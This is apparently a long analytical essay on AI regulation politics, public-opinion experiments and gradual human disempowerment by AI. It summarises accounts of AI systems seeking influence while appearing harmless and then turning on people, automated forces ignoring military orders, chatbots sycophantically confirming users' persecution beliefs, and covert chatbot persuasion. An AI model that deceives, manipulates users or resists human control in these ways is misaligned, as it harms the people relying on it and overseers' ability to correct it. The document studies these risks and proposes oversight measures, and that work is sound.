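Altman's requests to legislators changed a great deal in two years. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that regulation of AI was "essential". In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he also said that people were "rightly anxious" about the technology. At the hearing he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, as Fortune (2025) reported when he returned to the Senate.

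He returned on 8 May 2025 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The table combines his written statements with what he told the senators in 2025.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build powerful models | The government should consider licences or registration above a threshold of capability | No request in his written statement |
| Testing before release | Internal and outside tests, with published results | A requirement would be "disastrous" |
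| Safety standards | The government should help experts write and update them | "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| Other countries | Possible oversight by an international body | American-led AI, with data centers in partner countries |
| What AI will do soon | "Significant economic impacts" in the near term | AGI during President Trump's time in office |

The word "disastrous" comes from Lima-Strong's (2025) summary in *Transcript*. Altman made the remark about standards in answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, who asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes.

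Altman agreed that a "risk-based approach" to regulation made sense and said, "Of course there need to be some guardrails." But he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and he cited the light rules of the early internet as a model.

The two hearings show that Altman came to want less regulation, but they are weaker evidence that he used a calm forecast to get it. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) called AGI potentially the most powerful tool people had ever made and told senators that "the stakes could not be higher". He did not promise in this written statement that daily life would stay the same. His main argument was that the United States had to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, an argument that is strongest if AI is about to change everything.

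The audience had changed too. In 2023 the senators mostly wanted to discuss safety, but in 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said that even having government agencies write guidance for AI developers was like something out of Orwell. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have seen that a request for licences had no chance.

### Little for legislatures to do

OpenAI's November 2025 post comes closer to basing policy on the forecast. Alongside its prediction about daily life, OpenAI set out a different policy for each of the two schools of thought about AI. If AI is a normal technology, it wrote, the usual tools of public policy should work. It concluded that most developers and "almost all deployments" of AI at the time should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and that companies should not have to follow a different law in each of the 50 states.

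In the other case, superintelligence arrives too fast for society to adapt in the normal way. OpenAI wrote that people should then "not expect typical regulation to be able to do much either". The company said it would instead work closely with the executive branches of several governments, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

Together, these two arguments imply that legislatures have little to do, because new laws would be mostly unnecessary if change is slow and mostly useless if it is fast.

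The step from "normal" to "lightly regulated" in the first argument is too quick. Governments heavily regulate aircraft and medicines, which are normal technologies. In the same post, OpenAI praised building codes and fire standards for saving countless lives, and most places legally require builders to follow them.

The second argument has a timing problem. The European Union's AI Act came into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it. At that pace, a law begun the day OpenAI published its post would come into force in February 2029, almost a year after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A government that waits for proof that AI has stopped being normal will probably start too late. Such delays support OpenAI's claim that typical regulation would struggle in a fast transition, but they are also a reason to start writing the rules while AI still seems normal.

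OpenAI could fairly answer that the phrase "almost all deployments" leaves room for strict rules on the few most powerful systems. It also wrote that accountability to public institutions mattered most, and that the whole field might need to slow down before AI could improve itself. The post is best read as arguing for light rules on ordinary products and close supervision of the most advanced research. But officials and companies would work out much of that supervision between them, and voters can see and influence such arrangements far less easily than they can a law.

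### What good news about AI does to people's opinions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people want less regulation after being told that superintelligence will leave daily life much the same. The closest is an experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026).

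In October and early November 2024, they gave most of these people a short statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In a control group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

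| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The optimistic statement reduced demand for political action, as the critics fear, but the effect was small. It changed the minds of about one in 25 of the people who would otherwise have wanted politicians to act, and a clear majority still wanted action. Nearly all of the change came from people who had been pessimistic about AI.

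Bad news had a much larger effect (6.7 points) than good news (2.6 points). The difference, 4.1 points, is almost exactly what the balanced statement added. This suggests that people who hear a reassuring forecast and an equally strong warning will want more intervention than people who hear neither. Altman's forecasts compete with Amodei's and with Altman's own warnings, so they may have almost no overall effect on public demand for intervention.

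Although people who read the balanced statement were more likely to want politicians to act, they were less likely to say they would sign a petition. Hearing that AI might be wonderful or terrible may convince people that somebody should act but leave them unsure what to ask for. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition online.

Unexpectedly, people who read any of the statements, including the optimistic one, became slightly more likely to support redistribution, and perhaps tougher rules for big technology companies. So some readers of the optimistic statement seem to have said that politicians should stay out, but then supported policies that politicians would have to pass. They may not have held firm views on either question.

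The effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the groups no longer differed. Altman, however, has repeated his message for nearly three years, and news outlets have repeated it too. An experiment in which people read a short statement once can't measure the effect of that repetition. But the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed at about half since 2023, so if the repetition has had an effect, it has at most stopped concern from rising.

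Another American experiment, in May 2024, found that good news about AI had no effect on support for regulation. People who read a mock news article about AI's benefits became more favourable to developing it, but they thought federal regulation was just as important as did people who had read only a definition of AI. An article about the risks made regulation seem more important, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

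The two experiments may not really conflict, because small effects need very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a share p₁ to a share p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For a fall from 64% to 61.4%, that is about 5,400 people in each group. Battiston and colleagues had 2,773 people in the optimistic group and 3,304 in the control group, so they were somewhat lucky to find an effect of this size, and the margin of error around it runs from almost zero to about 5 points.

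Researchers could test the critics' claim properly on an ordinary polling budget. They would show people Altman's own words, with his name attached for some readers and removed for others. One group could read that the transition will feel "impressive but manageable", and another could read the same passage with his warnings about jobs left in. The researchers would then ask whether people want new rules, how urgent those rules are, and how AI ranks against other problems. They would need to repeat the message over several weeks and return later to see whether any effect lasted.

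### Whether warnings create demand

If calm forecasts lower the demand for rules, frightening ones should raise it. That depends on what the warning is about.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told some that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. People given any date were, on average, more worried about unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

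When the researchers looked at each date separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have been more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If people discount forecasts that sound extreme, they may discount a company head's promise of a painless superintelligence for the same reason.

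The experiment weakens the critics' case because it suggests people's policy preferences don't depend much on when they think AI will arrive. But Menon and Zhang varied the date, not how the change would feel. A person could expect AI to transform work in 2030 and still want no new policy because Altman has said people will cope.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the related accusation that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five, with short introductions, about either AI destroying humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that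 they would differ in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

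So worrying about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about others. Likewise, a forecast that superintelligence will be gentle might calm people about superintelligence but leave them just as angry about chatbots' effects on children. Governments may work differently, since a committee that spends a year on extinction risk has less time for other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle how such messages affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

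Campaigners have found that present harms also do more to make people want rules. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about extinction came last in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of famous warnings, including the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman signed, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

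A year later the polling firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the case for safety rules that worked with all the groups began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and only after that to the possibility of AI threatening people by itself. Focus groups are too small to represent a country, but the result agrees with the earlier one.

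If this is right, voters probably care less about Altman's descriptions of life after superintelligence than about whether their children can find work. A forecast of calm could still lower the demand for rules by making people less worried about jobs. The optimistic statement in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues had some effect on that worry.

### From what people want to what legislators do

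People already want more AI regulation than they have. In a survey reported in The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65% of Americans said their government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found similar views in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, they asked people to choose between packages of rules, varying the features at random to measure how much each one mattered. People generally preferred safety to innovation, rules made by governments to rules made by companies, and international rules to national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that existing policy often differs from what the public wants.

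This weakens the critics' argument. If two-thirds of voters want more regulation and legislators have not supplied it, another 2.6 points of support would probably not have changed much. The obstacle is more likely that few people base their vote on the issue. In five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Battiston and colleagues add that parties have little to gain from the subject, because voters have moderate views on it and nobody yet knows who will win or lose from AI.

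A calm forecast could lower the priority people give AI more than it lowers their support for regulating it. Someone who thinks AI needs strict rules but expects the next ten years to be manageable has little reason to put it ahead of rent or health care. None of the experiments described above measured whether reassurance lowers that priority, though willingness to sign a petition comes close.

Altman also probably reached few voters directly with the forecast. Ars Technica put the readership of his essay *The Gentle Singularity* at nearly 600,000. If all of those readers were American adults, and the essay affected them as much as the optimistic statement affected people in the experiment, then 2.6% of them would have stopped wanting politicians to intervene. That is about 15,600 people, or one American adult in 17,000.

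If the forecast has weakened regulation, it has more likely done so through the few thousand people who write and enforce the rules than through the public. These officials read such essays, meet company heads and call them as witnesses. Their opinions can also change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and from 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Republicans' support for regulating AI rose notably between the two. The surveys can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from that of the alarming statements its makers were signing at the time. But if officials' support can rise noticeably in about a year, reassurance might lower it again. That could happen without any change in public opinion, in which case surveys of voters would not detect it.

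### Motive and effect

Altman's published writing can't show why he predicts a gentle transition, because a chief executive who believed the forecast would write much the same essay as one who only found it useful. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Faggella, who expects the singularity to be anything but gentle, as saying that Altman's incentives "make it hard to say otherwise". Those incentives are a good reason not to treat Altman's word as evidence that the transition will be gentle, but they don't show that he disbelieves it. Jones and other economists also expect AI's effects to build up slowly, and have set out their reasons in equations. Altman also repeatedly volunteers things that someone trying only to reassure would leave out, such as his expectation that someone will use AI to make a pathogen. Internal documents, or a comparison of what OpenAI tells legislators in private with what it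 says in public, would be better evidence of his motive than his essays.

Calm may also help governments make good rules. A legislature that acts in the week after a disaster tends to ban whatever caused it, and frightened voters may support measures that do little for safety, such as licences that can protect large companies from smaller rivals unable to afford the paperwork. But calm helps only if somebody uses the time to write rules. A forecaster can say that life will feel normal for a few years and urge legislators to write the rules now. In his best-known essays, Altman has mostly said instead that life will feel normal and people will adapt, which gives legislators nothing to do.

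Alarm can also serve companies. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in Noema magazine that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. According to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he thinks that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they "stop asking whether it should be built" and leave the future to a few technologists. Pethokoukis attributes nearly the same effect to Altman's cheerful essay. Both messages rest on the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which may discourage regulation more than the tone of either one does.

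Critics often add that the warnings attract investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success both attracted the investment and made people worry. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

In November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, which is evidence that the company wants some restraint. But according to Landymore, hacks and a series of technology outages had by then added urgency to fears about AI, so the call doesn't show what OpenAI would have asked for if those events hadn't happened.

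Limits that companies agree to adopt might reduce the demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies promised to pollute less. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that news of companies changing their practices could instead increase support for a law, depending on people's politics, perhaps because people learned from it that there was a problem to solve.

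AI companies have not reached the point that Malhotra and colleagues describe. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one, and OpenAI has invited every leading company to share its commitment on human control. If the companies all adopted a modest limit, officials might feel that the problem was being handled. Evidence from environmental policy suggests that this could weaken the case for a law more than any forecast about daily life would.

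## How a transition that feels gradual could take power from people

Voters can get new laws only while governments have reasons to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove most of those reasons without anyone planning it and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. People would lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to AI that each seemed sensible at the time.

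Most critics of Altman's forecast doubt that the transition will be gradual. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it may be, and that life may feel comfortable for a long time, but they think people could still lose all say over their future, possibly permanently.

### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately steer institutions when they vote, go on strike or buy from a competitor. Institutions also depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than voting to keep institutions serving people's interests, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

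Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work too. If AI did all this work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people, with less money to spend, would have less influence over what companies make.

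Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, and guards sometimes refuse. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could write, spread and preserve ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the human communities it ruined.

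This argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The owners, by competing with each other, could still build a society that no longer needs most people.

### A government that stops needing its workers

A hypothetical country taxes both wages and the profits of AI companies at 25%, and pays half the revenue back to people as benefits. The figures below, in billions of dollars a year, are invented and leave out all other income and taxes.

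| Year | Wages | AI profits | Tax revenue | People's income after tax and benefits | Share of that income from benefits | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 | 30 | 150 | 503 | 15% | 95% |
| 10 | 600 | 400 | 250 | 575 | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 625 | 40% | 25% |
| 30 | 200 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 650 | 77% | 5% |

Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, and those that don't adopt it lose customers. For the first ten years wages still rise, and the tax on AI pays for better hospitals. Then people start to lose their jobs, so the government spends more on benefits, which most voters want. After 30 years people have 29% more to spend than at the start, and many of them no longer have to work.

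But their bargaining power has collapsed. A year-long strike by a tenth of workers would have cost the government 9.5% of its revenue at the start, but would cost it only 0.5% in year 30. If AI companies moved a tenth of their profits abroad, the government would have lost 0.5% of its revenue at the start and would lose 9.5% in year 30. A minister could ignore the strikers and give the companies what they ask for without being corrupt, because the companies' taxes pay for everyone's benefits.

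A government funded mainly by taxes on wages earns back much of what it spends on schools. By year 30 the government earns back very little, so schools are an easy place to save money. AI also takes over tax inspection and much of policing because it is cheaper and takes no bribes. This removes the officials who might have refused an unjust order. Elections continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

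The benefits protect people from poverty but make them more dependent on the state, just as the state comes to need them less. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund, according to the commentary *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*. People who owned shares in such a fund outright would probably be in a stronger position than people who relied on benefits that a minister could cut, but they would still depend on a government to protect their property.

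Some countries, such as oil producers, already live partly on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that doesn't need to tax its people has less reason to consult them, and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found its oil and is still very democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse, police the streets and pay ordinary taxes, and no country has yet had a government that needs almost none of its people.

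### Why people might not resist

At every stage in the example, the people who would have to object are better off than they were ten years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth and apparent prosperity to hide the loss of influence. They compare this loss to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little power in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever.

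Anyone who objects has to compete with people who don't. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that lets AI make its decisions in seconds, and a country that keeps human commanders may fear a rival that has replaced them. So a manager or a general who dislikes handing decisions to AI can still have good reasons to do it.

Companies can influence the institutions that people might use to restrain them, such as governments that could pass laws against replacing too many workers. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and people's attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same with far more money, and then use the resulting laws to make even more. People who have grown close to AI companions may also take the companies' side.

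People also get used to changes, so they would judge each new handover of power against a world in which they had already given up a good deal of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. "There are still clouds and trees and cats," he said, but the systems that run the world would be far beyond human understanding (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Altman's prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes could also come true in the world Harari fears.

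In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People eventually struggle to afford food or housing, even though the economy is very rich, and by then they have little bargaining power left.

### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Christiano, who warned in 2026 of a much faster takeover, described a slow one in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He observed that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can experiment until reported crime falls, but it may achieve this by discouraging people from reporting crimes instead of preventing them. He argued that AI would make people much better at reaching measurable goals and only a little better at reaching the goals they care about.

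In Christiano's story, investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. Laws seem to solve problems because AI has become so good at creating that impression. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but educated people disagree about whether life is getting better or worse. There may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure.

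The second half of his story ends abruptly. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. At first they would gain it by being useful and appearing harmless. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause so many automated systems to fail at once that people could not recover, and the influence-seeking systems would stop acting harmless.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the two kinds of danger decisive and accumulative. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, hacking and job losses, that gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. People usually consider these smaller problems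 separately from extinction.

| Account | What builds up | Whether AI needs goals of its own | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | No | Possibly without any visible event |
| Christiano, first half | Success at goals that are easy to measure | No, only goals that people chose badly | People slowly lose control |
| Christiano, second half | AI systems that seek influence | Yes | Probably a sudden chain of failures |
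| Kasirzadeh | Damage from many smaller harms | No | A trigger causes a collapse |

In the last two accounts, a survey of daily life a year before the end might show few problems, because a fragile society can look the same as a robust one until something tests it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving in year 10 of the example, the government would still get 60% of its revenue from wages and people would still have most of their bargaining power. The assumption looks safer after the progress of 2026, but a war, a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could still interrupt that progress.

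### Could people notice and recover?

AI itself might protect people. If everyone had an assistant as capable as the government's, those assistants could read every bill, explain who would gain from it and help millions of people negotiate together. Kulveit and colleagues reply that getting AI systems to follow their designers' intentions is not enough. An honest assistant might tell a factory owner that automation will weaken workers everywhere, and then correctly advise her to automate before her competitors do. It could also tell the workers that they were losing influence, but that would not make the owner need their labor again.

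This reply is strongest late in the process. In the early years, when people still have a lot of leverage, good advice could help them secure protections that would be hard to remove later, such as part ownership of the AI companies. Whether AI helps therefore depends on when people ask for advice and whether they trust it, though that trust can be misplaced, as it was for the manipulated investors Christiano describes.

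Another objection is that people would keep their legal rights. Shareholders could still dismiss a company's directors, and voters could still dismiss a government. Pensioners show that people can keep their income and political power long after they stop working. But pensioners live among workers whom the state needs. Many of those workers are pensioners' children, and they expect to be pensioners themselves. Most people also own few shares, so shareholders' rights would protect a small group much better than everyone else.

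Christiano doubts that legal authority would be enough to let even the people who hold it keep control. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Their attempts to respond depend on the same systems. This scenario requires AI that disobeys, so it is a less general worry than the one about bargaining power.

Even if change came slowly, people might be unable to correct their mistakes. In his 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In his scenario, AIs would by then be doing almost everything in the world. They wouldn't want to reverse the change, and together they could stop people from reversing it.

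Reversing course can become too expensive even if AI never resists. In the imaginary country, giving up the tax on AI profits would cost the government 5% of its revenue in year 0, 40% in year 10 and 95% in year 30. The evidence for reversing course gets stronger over the same period, so acting is cheapest when the evidence is weakest. A country that slows down alone may also fall behind economically and militarily. A slow transition helps only if people act early, which would probably require an agreement between countries.

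At Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term futures, rejected what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he argued that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, and heard what AI can do now, would have expected far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. He added that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people.

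He is right about the record so far, and it should make people less confident in the theory. But the record can't refute the theory, because wages also rise for the first ten years in the example. Sceptics also doubt that AI will ever replace the last human officials. Henry Farrell and Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that AGI does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need some people, though perhaps too few to give everyone else much influence.

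### Signs of lost influence in conversations with AI

Researchers have begun to look for the problem on a much smaller scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that risked distorting people's picture of reality, leading them to judgements that were not really their own, or getting them to act against their own values. In its summary of the study, Anthropic defines a severe case as one where AI has influenced a user so extensively that their independent judgement is fundamentally compromised.

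Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts them at one conversation in 1,300 for distorted reality and one in 6,000 for distorted actions, or about 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. Claude sometimes agreed enthusiastically that a user was being persecuted, and sometimes wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

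Sharma and colleagues also found that the risk had increased over time, and that users rated riskier conversations more highly. This fits the theory well, since a company that trained its AI to please people could end up weakening their judgement. But the researchers only measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't tell from a conversation what someone did next or would have done without AI. The risk might also have increased because different people were using Claude, or because users had begun to bring it more personal problems.

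Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, but that paper is about people losing influence, not about their judgement getting worse. A person with excellent judgement could still lose all influence over a government that no longer needed her taxes, and the users whose judgement Claude weakened kept their jobs and their votes.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

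AI companies might also weaken people's influence by quietly changing their opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, using a chatbot service built for the study. The voters used the service normally for four weeks before being randomly divided into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

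| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot rarely got an opening. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to the service to encourage talk about the economy. Those it did reach hardly changed their minds either. The covert instruction increased the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on each person it reached was about

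0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time, which is a point against the idea that small nudges must add up.

People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it difficult to persuade people without being noticed just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

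The result is limited good news about one way of losing control. The researchers tested a single issue, told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. Their participants knew they were in a study. A longer campaign, or one that covered many issues, might work better, though it would also be easier to detect. The open conversation worked very well, so people who deliberately ask AI how to vote could be much easier to influence. Few did so in 2026. In the last week of September, only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation.

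In the worked example, the government can lose its reason to provide what people want, even if it knows exactly what that is and never changes anyone's mind.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up some decisions to AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even wrong, just as it would be wrong to insist on human drivers if self-driving cars were safer.

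Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

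Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called for people to keep control of the future. Neither named Anthropic. The day Mills's report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

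Castro reports that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he supported democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on handing over decisions. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's main defence was that letting AI govern society is different from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is fair and answers the accusation that he wants AI to rule, but it offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, in which nobody asks AI to govern. The imaginary government hands over tax inspections, benefit claims and the drafting of laws, all of which are tasks. Amodei also said that society might need to slow or stop some automation, for instance where it threatens severe job losses. A rule like that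 would be more useful than the distinction.

His complaint about slogans also applies to OpenAI, which wants people to stay in control of the future but sells agents that do their work for them. OpenAI published Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) a week before the dispute, with a note that it reflects only his own views.

Other people defend a handover openly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. People could at least debate and refuse Alexander's proposal, but they may never be asked about a gradual handover.

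### Measuring a loss that people don't feel

Surveys of happiness or daily routine would miss this loss of power, since people in the imaginary country grow steadily richer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of workers and other capital. They also suggest tracking what proportion of major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of what people read and watch still comes mainly from people.

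| Measurement | Sign of lost influence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue from wages | A long decline | A government may still answer to its voters, as Norway's does |
| How often policy changes when majority opinion does | A weaker connection than before | The connection was imperfect before AI |
| Deliberate errors that human reviewers catch in AI's work | Reviewers catch fewer | Real errors may be harder to spot |
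| Answers that chatbots give to the same political questions each month | A shift towards their makers' interests | Answers should also change when the facts do |
| Practice shutdowns of AI systems | Staff take longer to restore basic services | A planned drill is easier than a crisis |

Velez and colleagues recommend regular audits of chatbots' answers, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. An outside auditor could run these audits without a company's permission, while most of the other tests need access to offices and companies that may not want to know the result.

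Planting deliberate errors would show whether people are really checking an AI system's decisions. Suppose officials approve 99% of a system's decisions on benefit claims. They might be checking carefully and finding few mistakes, or they might have stopped reading. Now suppose an auditor secretly adds 100 wrong decisions each year, and the officials catch 90 in the first year but only 30 in the fifth. They have lost most of their control over the system, though their approval rate may have hardly changed and they may feel as much in charge as ever. Tax records go back decades, but the number of planted errors officials would have caught in 2026 can't be measured later.
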